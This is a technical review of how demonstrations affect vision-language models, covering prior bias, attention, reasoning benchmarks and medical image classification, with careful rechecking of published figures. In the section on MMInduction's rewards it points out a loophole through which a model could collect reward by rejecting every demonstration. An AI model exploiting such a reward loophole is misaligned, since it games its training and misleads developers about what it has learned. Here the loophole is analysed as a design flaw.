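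Training priors can be very strong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving an animal an extra leg. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered animals, they counted the legs correctly only 2.1% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number. GPT-5 counted the legs correctly 4.8% of the time.

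The models may fail even when their vision encoders detect the extra leg. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small VLM. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy, while the full VLM scored 49.7%, no better than chance. The encoder's output apparently contains the leg count, but the VLM doesn't use it. However, an image editor had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have relied partly on traces of the editing. *CounterCount* (2026) traces such biases to the language models that VLMs are built on.

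### Recalling and looking

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model uses the examples in its prompt to infer a hidden concept that they share. They tested this on small models trained on artificial text. The Princeton researchers apply the idea to strategies for answering a question about an image:

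`p(A | query, D) = Σ_s p(A | query, s) · p(s | query, D)`

Each strategy s gives every answer A a probability, and the model averages these probabilities, weighting each strategy based on the set of demonstrations D.

Suppose there are two strategies, "recall" and "look", and the possible answers are 1 to 5. "Recall" gives an animal's usual number of legs a probability of 0.96 and each other number 0.01. "Look" gives the number in the picture 0.80 and each other number 0.05. The model starts with a weight of 0.9 on "recall" and 0.1 on "look". For the three-legged peacock, the probability of "3" is then:

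`0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.089`

Now we add one demonstration, a five-legged dog with the answer "5". By Bayes' rule, we multiply each strategy's weight by the probability it assigns to that answer, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. "Recall" gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "look" gets 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.08, which rescale to 0.10 and 0.90. The table also shows the result for a demonstration with an ordinary parrot and the answer "2".

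| Demonstration | Weight on "recall" | Weight on "look" | Probability of "2" | Probability of "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Five-legged dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Two-legged parrot | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The dog example changes the model's answer because "recall" can hardly explain its label. The parrot example fits both strategies but is slightly stronger evidence for "recall", which is more reliable on ordinary animals. Demonstrations therefore need to include exceptions, or at least cases where recall doesn't help.

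This account also predicts that the dog example makes the model less accurate on ordinary animals. For a two-legged peacock, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.94 to 0.82 because the model has moved to a less reliable strategy. If looking at the image hardly ever gave the right number, moving weight to that strategy would not help with any animal. These numbers are invented, and the researchers didn't measure such weights in a real model. The formula is also flexible enough to fit many results after the fact, so its predictions matter more than how well it describes the peacock.

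### Five tasks with ordinary and altered images

The Princeton researchers built a benchmark of 1,160 images, of which 650 are prior-consistent and 510 are prior-conflicting. The tasks are:

- **Counting**: how many legs an animal has.
- **Colour**: what colour an animal is, such as a pink raven.
- **Shape**: what shape a traffic sign is, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign.
- **Direction**: which way an object faces.
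- **Spatial relation**: where one object is relative to another.

They used Gemini to make the altered images and to generate or regenerate the ordinary ones, so that image style wouldn't reveal which ones were altered. Two of the researchers labelled each image without knowing the intended answer and kept it only if both gave that answer. This removed 426 of the 936 altered candidates.

Each prompt had between 0 and 32 demonstrations of the same task as the query. As far as possible, each answer appeared equally often and half the images were altered. If the demonstrations taught only the answer format, they should help about equally with ordinary and altered images.

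The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from 0 to 16 demonstrations for the two largest Qwen3-VL models.

| Task | 32B, altered | 32B, ordinary | 235B, altered | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |
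| Published average | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

The gains are much larger on altered images in every task, as the account predicts. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, because large models already name ordinary colours and shapes almost perfectly. But the 32B model had room to improve on ordinary images, where it scored 86.9% overall without demonstrations, and adding demonstrations did not raise its score.

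The direction task is weaker evidence than its large gains suggest. All its altered images, and none of its ordinary ones, show objects facing up or down. Demonstrations may have helped simply by making the model more willing to answer "up" or "down". The researchers acknowledge that this task can't separate the effect of a rare direction from that of a prior about the object.

The loss of 6 to 7 points in counting the legs of ordinary animals fits the account, which predicts such losses when looking is less reliable than recalling. But the published figures conflict. The counting task has 90 ordinary and 110 altered images, so the changes in the table imply an overall gain of about 15 points for the 32B model. The study gives 20.7, which would require accuracy on ordinary animals to have risen by about 6 points. Other averages are also slightly off. For example, weighting the 235B model's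 gains on altered images by the size of each task gives about 23 points, not the reported 27.2. The gain on altered images is clear, but its exact size and the loss in counting are uncertain.

### Smaller models and other families

Qwen3-VL's smaller versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, gained less on altered images, and their gains were less specific to those images. The 8B model lost 11.5 points on altered images in the direction task. Shuffling the answers among the demonstrations suggests why size matters. On simple images of shapes, 32 shuffled demonstrations lowered the 235B model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%, but the 2B model's only from 63.7% to 63.4%. The smallest model evidently made little use of which answer went with which picture.

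Some small models did much worse with demonstrations. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy at counting circles fell from 95.0% to 23.3% with 16 demonstrations, similar to the collapse Rostami found in other small models. The researchers suggest that very long prompts may be the cause.

They also report that models of about 30 billion parameters from five families all improved. But for three families, the published averages don't match the scores on the separate tasks. The last column below shows each average recalculated from those scores, weighted by the number of images.

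| Model | Published average, 0 → 16 demonstrations | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9 → 79.6 | 70.9 → 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1 → 64.7 | 62.4 → 64.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1 → 74.5 | 59.2 → 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4 → 70.6 | 67.4 → 70.6 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2 → 86.6 | 75.6 → 86.6 |

InternVL3.5 gained at most 6.2 points on any task, so its average gain can't be 18.3 points if the task scores are correct. In leg counting, Gemma-4 rose from 42.0% to 76.4%, while InternVL3.5 went from 30.0% to 30.6% and Qwen2.5-VL from 30.0% to 31.0%. The evidence that demonstrations help is therefore strong for Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 at this size, but weak for InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

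### What the demonstrations contribute

The Princeton researchers varied the demonstrations for Qwen3-VL 32B on the leg-counting task to find out which part of a demonstration helps. Every row except the first has 16 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4 |
| The same, with blank images | 28.4 |
| Counting plain shapes | 43.5 |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6 |
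| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2 |

When the demonstrations had blank images, the model did slightly worse than with no demonstrations, and the same happened on the colour and shape tasks. So the model needed the pictures to benefit from the demonstrations. In the 2023 tests of question answering, by contrast, removing or blanking the pictures had made little difference.

Examples that counted plain shapes produced about half the gain, even though circles have no usual number for an image to contradict. Part of the benefit therefore comes from showing the model that its task is to count what it sees. The full gain required examples with animals, half of which had legs added or removed.

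The demonstrations also helped when the prompt stated the prior outright. Adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered accuracy without demonstrations from 33.0% to 28.9%. With that sentence in the prompt, sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy to 51.0%, compared with 53.7% without the sentence. Letting the models reason before answering did not consistently improve results.

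### From the peacock to its legs

The researchers then searched inside the models for the shift from relying on training to relying on the image. They used two methods that match each visual token's internal vector to the words it most resembles. For the peacock, tokens that match "peacock" are prior cues, and tokens that match "leg" are grounding cues. A token that matches both counts as a prior cue.

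With 16 demonstrations, four models from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 families attended less to the prior cues and more to the grounding cues as they answered. In Qwen3-VL 32B, attention to the average prior cue fell by 0.0029 and attention to the average grounding cue rose by 0.0012. These changes are sizeable, since equal attention across a query image's 256 visual tokens would give each about 0.0039.

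Attention alone doesn't prove that prior cues cause the errors, so the researchers also blocked the answer from attending to the prior-cue tokens in prompts without demonstrations. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens that were neither kind of cue.

| Setting | Qwen3-VL 32B, counting | Qwen3-VL 32B, colour | Gemma-4 31B, counting | Gemma-4 31B, colour |
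|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 32.1 | 80.3 | 40.9 | 82.5 |
| Random tokens hidden | 28.2 | 83.8 | 36.5 | 82.5 |
| Prior cues hidden | 46.3 | 95.3 | 58.8 | 91.7 |
| 16 demonstrations | 54.4 | 92.2 | 73.9 | 92.8 |

Hiding the prior cues worked better than hiding random tokens on all five tasks in both models. In the opposite test, hiding the grounding cues lowered Qwen3-VL's counting accuracy with 16 demonstrations from 54.4% to 24.3%.

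This is good evidence that recognising the animal causes many of the errors. It is weaker evidence that demonstrations work by moving attention away from the animal, since two interventions can have similar effects for different reasons. A more direct test would include the demonstrations but hold the model's attention to the query image as it was without them. If the demonstrations then stopped helping, the shift in attention would be the likely reason they had helped.

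### Selecting an ability or creating one

If a model can't count reliably from an image, demonstrations that make it rely on the image should help little. The gains on altered animals were indeed smaller for four and five legs than for lower counts. To test counting without animals, the Princeton researchers used 450 pictures of simple shapes, 50 for each count from 8 to 16. Demonstrations did not reliably improve accuracy, and for some counts, including 10 and 15, the model did worse than without them.

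The researchers conclude that demonstrations can select an ability the model already has but do not consistently strengthen a weak one. This conclusion fits their results, but it applies to abilities such as counting, not to rules. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-VL worked out unknown operators from examples by combining abilities it already had (reading numbers and doing arithmetic) in a way not described in the prompt.

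They also propose using demonstrations to diagnose errors. If examples correct an error, the model already had the ability, and if they don't, it probably lacks it. The first inference is much safer than the second. Demonstrations hardly improved leg counting in InternVL3.5, but that could mean the model uses demonstrations poorly. Vo and colleagues' classifier also shows that information can be present in a model that doesn't use it.

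### Tests that allow a shortcut

Vo and colleagues had already tested demonstrations on two models, with mixed results. They showed each model one ordinary four-legged animal and one five-legged animal, both correctly labeled. GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and its reasoning sometimes included doubts about the labels. Their conclusion that demonstrations don't help is therefore broader than their own results support.

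The Princeton researchers blame the small number of demonstrations and the lack of variety in the answers. That is plausible for o4-mini, though they didn't test it with more demonstrations. When Vo and colleagues added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% accuracy. But about three quarters of the test animals were five-legged mammals, so a model could have got most of them right by answering "5" without counting. With the same hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number but was right only 8.3% of the time.

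Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, reported much larger effects. They gave eight demonstrations to GPT-4o and to six models without instruction tuning, ranging from 4 to 80 billion parameters. The tests covered three things that the models would rarely have met in training, or that contradicted it:

- **Flipped labels**: the demonstrations answer "yes" when a description of the image is wrong and "no" when it is right.
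- **Unanswerable questions**: the right response is to say that the answer is unknown.
- **Counting letters**: the image shows a word, and the question might be how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry".

With random demonstrations, none of the models followed the flipped labels. When Xu and colleagues chose demonstrations whose text resembled the query's, all six smaller models followed the flipped labels, and their accuracy against the true answers fell well below 50%. GPT-4o kept giving true answers, and the researchers speculate that its safety training prevented it from giving false ones.

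The next table shows accuracy on the other two tests for three of the models, with random demonstrations.

| Model | Unanswerable, none | Unanswerable, eight | Letters, none | Letters, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 17.4 | 73.2 | 9.4 | 60.4 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 0.6 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 33.4 | 77.4 | 91.4 |

The Princeton researchers object that a model could learn to flip its answers, or to say "I don't know", without relying on the image. The objection is strong for unanswerable questions, because all 500 test questions were unanswerable. Xu and colleagues mixed answerable questions into the demonstrations to discourage models from always declining, but they didn't measure how often the models declined questions they could have answered. Choosing demonstrations with similar questions raised IDEFICS-9B's score to 74.8%, which suggests the wording of a question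 helped the model decide when to decline.

The objection is only partly right for flipped labels. A model can learn the reversal from text, but it still has to judge whether the description fits the image to apply the reversal correctly. The test can't show that a model trusts the image more, because it scores answers as correct when they contradict the image.

Counting letters requires reading the picture, but the possible answers are few and probably unevenly distributed. Emu1, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored between 77.8% and 79.4% with every method of choosing demonstrations. It would get such steady scores if it had only learned to give the most common count. A test with balanced answers, like the Princeton benchmark, would have ruled this out.

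### Why examples can also increase hallucination

Shukor and colleagues found that more demonstrations made some models mention more objects that weren't in the image, which seems to contradict the Princeton result. Both could be right, because the studies differ in at least four ways.

The obvious difference is the models. Shukor and colleagues used OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, which, unlike the newer models, don't let the query attend directly to the demonstration images. But architecture can't be the whole explanation, since demonstrations made IDEFICS-9B much better at declining unanswerable questions but didn't make it invent fewer objects.

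The task and how it is scored also matter. A leg-counting question is about one feature of the image and has one right answer. A captioning task doesn't specify what to mention, and CHAIR penalises any object that isn't in the image, including common objects that the model may have picked up from the example captions.

The content of the demonstrations may matter most. Shukor and colleagues chose ordinary photographs and captions at random, and nothing in them showed that the usual objects might be absent. In the worked example, a demonstration showing an ordinary parrot shifted weight slightly towards recall, and 32 such demonstrations would shift it further. The Princeton prompts instead included altered images for which recall gives the wrong answer.

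Neither study varied these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would give a current model captioning demonstrations in which an expected object is missing from the image, such as a laid table without a fork, and compare its captions with those it writes after ordinary demonstrations. If the Bayesian account is right, the model should mention fewer objects that aren't there after seeing the demonstrations with missing objects.

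## Complex reasoning from worked examples

Harder tasks may require both induction, which means working out a general rule from particular cases, and deduction, which means applying a rule to a new case. Suppose one image shows the numbers 2 and 5 with the answer 11, and another shows 3 and 4 with the answer 13. A model might induce the rule "multiply the numbers and add 1". If the query shows 4 and 6, it can then deduce the answer 25.

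Induction is the less certain step because both demonstrations also fit the rule "three times the first number plus the second", which gives 18 for the query. A model could apply that rule with correct arithmetic and still get the wrong answer.

Many reasoning benchmarks don't require induction from the demonstrations, because the query alone specifies the task. In these benchmarks, demonstrations can only show a method, a useful fact or the answer format.

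### Demonstrations from another dataset

A model that learns a method from its demonstrations should still benefit when they come from a different dataset with the same type of task. *Mimicking or Reasoning*, from Georgia Tech, tested this with TextVQA, whose questions are about text in an image, and OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations from the query's own dataset but seldom with more from the other one. The next table gives accuracy for two newer models with 16 demonstrations, chosen at random or retrieved by similarity to the query.

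| Questions | Source of demonstrations | IDEFICS2-8B: none | Random | Retrieved | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: none | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | TextVQA | 64.6 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 76.2 |
| TextVQA | OK-VQA | 64.6 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 75.5 |
| OK-VQA | OK-VQA | 56.5 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 54.9 | 58.8 |
| OK-VQA | TextVQA | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 48.5 |

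Examples from the other dataset often hurt performance, but not always. IDEFICS2 answered TextVQA questions better with examples from OK-VQA than with examples from TextVQA itself. Qwen2.5-VL did worse on TextVQA with examples from either source. Its biggest loss was on OK-VQA, where it scored 10 points lower with retrieved TextVQA examples than with retrieved OK-VQA examples. Perhaps the TextVQA examples led it to read out words from the image when the question required outside knowledge.

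Some of these losses are due to the form of the answers, because only exact matches counted as correct. The researchers also show cases where IDEFICS2 copied an answer from a demonstration, but they don't measure how often it did this. When they tested newer models on two other datasets and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers, neither source of demonstrations was consistently better.

### Adding the reasoning to each example

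A question and its answer may be too little to learn a method from. One question in the Georgia Tech study shows several objects with their masses and volumes and asks how many will sink in water. The answer "0" doesn't explain how to find out. A written solution does: divide each mass by its volume, then compare the result with the density of water. Researchers call such a series of written steps a chain of thought. If C is the chain, the model now predicts both a chain and an answer:

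`(C_q, Y_q) = M((I_1, Q_1, C_1, Y_1), ..., (I_n, Q_n, C_n, Y_n), (I_q, Q_q))`

The researchers first had each model write its own reasoning for the demonstrations. In another version, the model rewrote the dataset's explanations in the model's usual format. The table shows accuracy on M³CoT, a set of multi-step questions about images, for three VLMs trained to reason before answering. All prompts except those in the first column had eight demonstrations.

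| Model | No demonstrations | Answers only | Own reasoning added | Supplied reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 | 53.1 | 50.6 | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 67.9 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 56.3 | 42.3 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

Demonstrations without reasoning lowered the accuracy of all three models, probably because they led the models to answer without reasoning first. Adding reasoning to the demonstrations recovered much of the lost accuracy, but no model finished more than about one point above its zero-shot level, and LLaVA-CoT remained more than five points below. The accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, another reasoning model, fell from 73.5% without demonstrations to 63.4% with eight, even though the demonstrations included its own reasoning.

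With eight demonstrations and reasoning, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved modestly from 71.4% to 74.7%, and VL-Rethinker-72B from 74.9% to 76.4%. The paper's conclusion that current VLMs can barely learn from demonstrations is therefore a little too strong. Some of the models, including VL-Rethinker and InternVL2.5-MPO, had also trained on versions of M³CoT, so they may have had little left to learn about the task.

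The researchers also conclude that the quality of the reasoning hardly matters, which holds for most of their models but not for InternVL2.5-4B-MPO. Removing demonstrations that this model had answered wrongly raised its M³CoT accuracy by 3.0 to 7.3 points, depending on how many demonstrations the prompt contained, though the model still did better with no demonstrations.

Reasoning that a model writes for itself can prompt it to use a method it already has, but can't give it a new one.

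### Right answers without the right rule

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning*, measured induction separately from final answers. They used MMIQ, a set of visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, and wrote down the correct rule for 200 of them. Three language models then voted on whether a VLM's reasoning contained that rule. Their votes agreed well with human judgments (Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

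The table shows percentages of all responses. The demonstrations were other puzzles, retrieved for their similarity to the query.

| Model | Right rule, no demonstrations | Right rule, three | Right answer, three | Right answer but wrong rule, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 37.3 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3 | 40.3 | 58.3 | 19.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 24.9 | 21.5 | 36.0 | 16.9 |
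| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.9 | 26.9 | 42.7 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.4 | 3.2 | 27.5 | 24.4 |

These models had more trouble finding the right rule than applying it. They seldom found it, but when they did, they gave the right answer about 90% of the time or more. When Qwen3-VL-8B had the wrong rule, it still answered about a quarter of the puzzles correctly, which is the rate expected from guessing among four options. Many of its correct answers may therefore be lucky guesses rather than the result of sound but hidden reasoning.

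Wang and colleagues interpret these results as a failure to learn rules from demonstrations. But each puzzle contains its own pattern, so a model can find the rule without demonstrations, and three of the five models found it more often with no demonstrations than with three. A puzzle retrieved as a demonstration may also look similar but follow a different rule. The test shows that models are bad at these puzzles and that similar puzzles hardly help, but it is weaker evidence of how well models infer a rule that appears only in the demonstrations.

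### Training a model to look for the rule

Wang and colleagues propose a method called MMInduction, which combines four changes. The first removes about 80% of the visual tokens, because images made up 68.5% of the MMIQ prompts and might crowd out the text. It divides each image into 16 regions and scores each token by how much its similarity to the other tokens in its region varies:

`v_i = (1 / (M − 1)) Σ_j (S_ij − m_i)²`

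M is the number of tokens in the region, S_ij is the similarity between tokens i and j, and m_i is the average similarity of token i to the others. Higher-scoring regions keep more tokens, and each region keeps its highest-scoring ones, for a total of 128 per image.

The formula can rank distinctive details below repeated ones. Suppose a region has three identical sky tokens and one bird token. Each sky token has a similarity of 1 to the other two and 0 to the bird, so its variance is above 0. The bird's similarities are all 0, so its variance is 0 and the method would drop it first. Real tokens are less uniform, so this may rarely matter.

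The second change redistributes attention, which Wang and colleagues found was concentrated on the first image. It works like DARA but learns a separate factor for each of an image's 128 tokens, so it can also emphasise parts of the image.

The third change structures the model's reasoning. The model examines each demonstration, decides whether it is useful, states a rule and applies that rule to the query. It first learns this format from solutions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

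The fourth change, used in the reinforcement learning that follows, adds two smaller rewards to the one for a correct answer:

`R = R_task + 0.25 R_helpful + 0.25 R_cite`

R_task is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a wrong format. R_helpful rewards the model for rejecting irrelevant demonstrations, which the researchers added to the prompts. R_cite rewards it for citing every demonstration it called helpful. The last two rewards, as described, have a loophole, because a model that rejects every demonstration earns both without having to cite any.

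The table shows how each part affected Qwen3-VL-8B with three demonstrations. MDK12 contains science and mathematics questions. LoRA and DARA used the same amount of training data as MMInduction, but most of theirs had answers without guided reasoning.

| Version | VQAv2 | MMIQ | MDK12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5 | 27.2 | 49.0 |
| LoRA | 84.9 | 35.6 | 53.0 |
| DARA | 86.2 | 37.4 | 54.8 |
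| Full MMInduction | 89.5 | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Without removing tokens | 87.1 | 36.5 | 53.3 |
| Without redistributing attention | 86.7 | 35.1 | 51.6 |
| Without either visual change | 88.7 | 35.3 | 53.1 |
| Without guided reasoning | 84.3 | 33.5 | 48.8 |
| Without the two smaller rewards | 88.9 | 37.7 | 54.9 |

Guided reasoning contributed the most, between 4 and 7 points. The two smaller rewards added less than one point each time. The visual changes are harder to judge separately, because removing both lowered scores less than removing only the attention change. Removing tokens seems to help only when the model also redistributes its attention.

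Ordinary LoRA training accounts for much of the improvement over the original model. On MMIQ, LoRA alone gained 8.4 points, compared with 10.6 for the full method. (The study's main results give MMInduction a slightly higher MMIQ score of 38.5%.) The model was trained on data that included the 2,323 MMIQ puzzles not in the test. The test had only 387 puzzles, so the small lead over DARA amounts to about two to four puzzles.

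There is better evidence that the method improves induction. With three demonstrations, the trained model found the right rule for 20.8% of the puzzles, up from 3.2% before training. Without demonstrations, it found the rule for only 3.4%, so it evidently didn't learn to reject all demonstrations. However, every training prompt contained demonstrations, so a prompt without any may have been unfamiliar. Five demonstrations made the reasoning so long that about 30% of responses failed.

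### Models that already reason

Models trained to write long reasoning before they answer may need worked examples less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that worked examples did not improve the reasoning of capable text models such as Qwen2.5, but they helped weaker ones. The experiments corrected for answer format, so a clearer format can't explain the weaker models' gains.

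Worked examples can also lower accuracy. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) prompted five open reasoning models with solved problems that included detailed reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, choosing the problems most similar to each query. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered it by 4% to 8%.

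*From Harm to Help* describes two causes, one of which is that a model copies steps from a problem that only looks similar. In the published example, a model reused the claim that two groups of the digits 1 to 8 each add up to 18, although the new problem was about divisibility by 22. This example shows copying but not a wrong conclusion, because the claim is also true for the new problem if each digit appears once. The digits add up to 36, and the sums of the digits in odd and even positions must differ by a multiple of 11, which is possible only if both sums are 18.

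The other cause is that the model fails to adapt the method. In one case, a demonstration ruled out neighbouring pairs by listing them all. The new problem required ruling out three occupied chairs in a row, but the model ruled out pairs again.

A possible remedy is to have the model compare the two problems, extract a general strategy and then solve the new problem without seeing the example's solution. GPT-4.1 scored 48% on AIME with this procedure, up from 34% when it answered directly. o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained only 2.7 points.

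By contrast, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that one worked example gave the best accuracy on AIME 2024 for three models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with improvements of 303% to 467% over a direct prompt. An improvement of 467% means the accuracy with the direct prompt was below 18%, which is very low for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The direct prompt may therefore have kept the model from reasoning properly.

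*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used far more examples. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning for each query became 24% shorter. With the same 128 examples but its reasoning mode off, it scored only 65.8%. Models without reasoning training did not improve reliably, even at 70 billion parameters.

These studies also differ in how they chose examples. *From Harm to Help* used the most similar problems, while Chung and colleagues found that similar problems worked less well than dissimilar or unselected ones for reasoning tasks. Two problems can share most of their wording and still need different methods. The Georgia Tech researchers found that for VLMs, too, retrieval by similarity generally did worse than random selection once models had to reason.

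With images, as Xue and colleagues found, a reasoning mode can help or hurt depending on the rest of the prompt.

### Whether the reasoning shows that a model used the images

A chain of thought can describe an image without the description influencing the answer, and it can cite a demonstration whose image the model didn't use. For example, MMInduction's citation reward checks whether the model mentions the demonstrations it called helpful, but not whether it used their images. A correct answer is also weak evidence of sound reasoning, since many right answers in Wang and colleagues' MMIQ tests came with a wrong rule.

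A better test is to change or remove an image and see what happens to the reasoning. *VIG* (2026) describes a measure of this kind, which it uses as a training reward for shorter reasoning. The model processes the same written chain twice, once with the image and once without its visual tokens. For each token y_t in the chain, the measure compares how uncertain the model is:

`g_t = H(y_t | text) − H(y_t | text, image)`

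H is entropy. Suppose a word in the chain is the number that a clock's hand points to. Without the image, all 12 numbers might be equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2.48. If the image makes the model certain, the entropy falls to 0 and g_t is 2.48. For a word such as "therefore", g_t would probably be close to 0.

Removing or swapping only the demonstration images would show how much the written chain of reasoning depends on them. To test whether the final answer depends on that chain, researchers would also have to alter it, for instance by changing a number read from a clock, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

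### Hidden rules and familiar tasks

Demonstrations help most clearly when they contain a rule that the model can't get from the query, as in the unknown-operator tasks, on which Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o improved greatly. In M³CoT and MMIQ, the query already contains the problem, so examples make the prompt longer and introduce other problems that the model may confuse with the one in the query.

Examples can also help with a familiar type of question. Wang and colleagues tested several models on MDK12 without any training. In the table, "similar" means the researchers retrieved the demonstrations by similarity.

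| Model | No demonstrations | Three random | Three similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.6 | 47.3 | 49.0 |

In a related test with three similar demonstrations, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 64.4% to 71.9% and Qwen3.5-397B's from 58.8% to 69.3%. A similar science question may supply a formula or fact that the query requires, or it may be so close to the query that its answer reveals the solution. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations. Random examples produced most of GPT-5.4's gain, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on similarity.

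When a task has a hidden rule, users should therefore choose demonstrations that exclude other plausible rules, as a third pair of numbers would in the arithmetic example. For a familiar task, they should first try a prompt without demonstrations, especially if the model already reasons before it answers.

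## Accuracy, confidence and fairness in medical images

Labelled medical images are scarce because specialists have to label them. A multimodal ICL method that needs ten examples of a disease instead of thousands would be very useful to a hospital, but only if doctors can tell when to trust its answers, because a wrong answer can harm a patient.

### Classifying cancer tissue

The best-known positive result comes from *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's late-2023 model, on small patches of microscope images. The model had to say whether lymph node tissue contained breast cancer in the PatchCamelyon dataset, and distinguish two kinds of bowel polyp in MHIST. The examples in the prompt were chosen at random or by image similarity, with equal numbers for each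 label. The table shows accuracy on 60 test images per dataset.

| Examples per label | MHIST, random | MHIST, retrieved | PatchCamelyon, random | PatchCamelyon, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 61.7 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 81.7 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 83.4 | 75.0 | 88.3 |

Without examples, GPT-4V identified every tumour patch in PatchCamelyon but also labelled 80% of the healthy patches as cancerous. With ten retrieved examples per label, this rate fell to 20%. The overall accuracy implies that the model then missed only one of the 30 tumour patches.

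Ferber and colleagues also trained four ordinary image classifiers on exactly the images in each prompt. GPT-4V beat the best of them by 3.3 points on MHIST and 6.6 on PatchCamelyon, or two and four test images. It did less well against classifiers with access to much more data. Phikon, a network trained on pathology images, was 10 points more accurate than GPT-4V on MHIST when it labelled each image by its nearest neighbours in the full dataset. On CRC100K, which has eight kinds of bowel tissue, five retrieved examples per label cut the gap between GPT-4V and the best specialised networks from about 62 points to between 18 and 19.

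Phikon also retrieved GPT-4V's examples from the whole labelled dataset, so the 83.4% and 88.3% don't show what a hospital could achieve with only 20 labelled images. The results with random examples, 73.3% and 75.0%, are closer to that situation. A hospital with enough labelled images for good retrieval could probably do better by using Phikon directly. The MHIST images were also easier than usual, because the test included only those on which all the pathologists had agreed.

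### Problems written by doctors

For *SMMILE*, Rabow, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited nine doctors and two medical students to write problems, each with examples that should help solve it. The benchmark has 111 problems from six specialties, with an average of 3.65 examples each. The researchers tested 15 models with and without the examples. A language model compared each free-text answer with the correct one, and clinicians also judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with examples.

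| Model | Free text, language model as judge | Free text, clinicians as judges | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6 → 49.9 | 33.3 → 43.2 | 49.7 → 58.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 → 36.2 | 39.2 → 44.1 | 56.1 → 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.9 → 42.6 | 26.1 → 31.5 | 52.3 → 54.7 |
| MedGemma-4B | 27.7 → 36.9 | 27.0 → 32.4 | 41.2 → 40.7 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 21.7 → 10.2 | 22.5 → 10.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

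The published average gain is 8 points, but it is 6.7 when calculated from the 15 models' scores and only 4.2 when calculated from the clinicians' ratings. Rabow and colleagues suspect that the language model grading the answers scored them too highly when they copied the wording of the examples. Even by its scores, seven models did worse than a program that picked one of the example answers at random. Medical training didn't reliably help, since LLaVA-Med's score fell by more than half.

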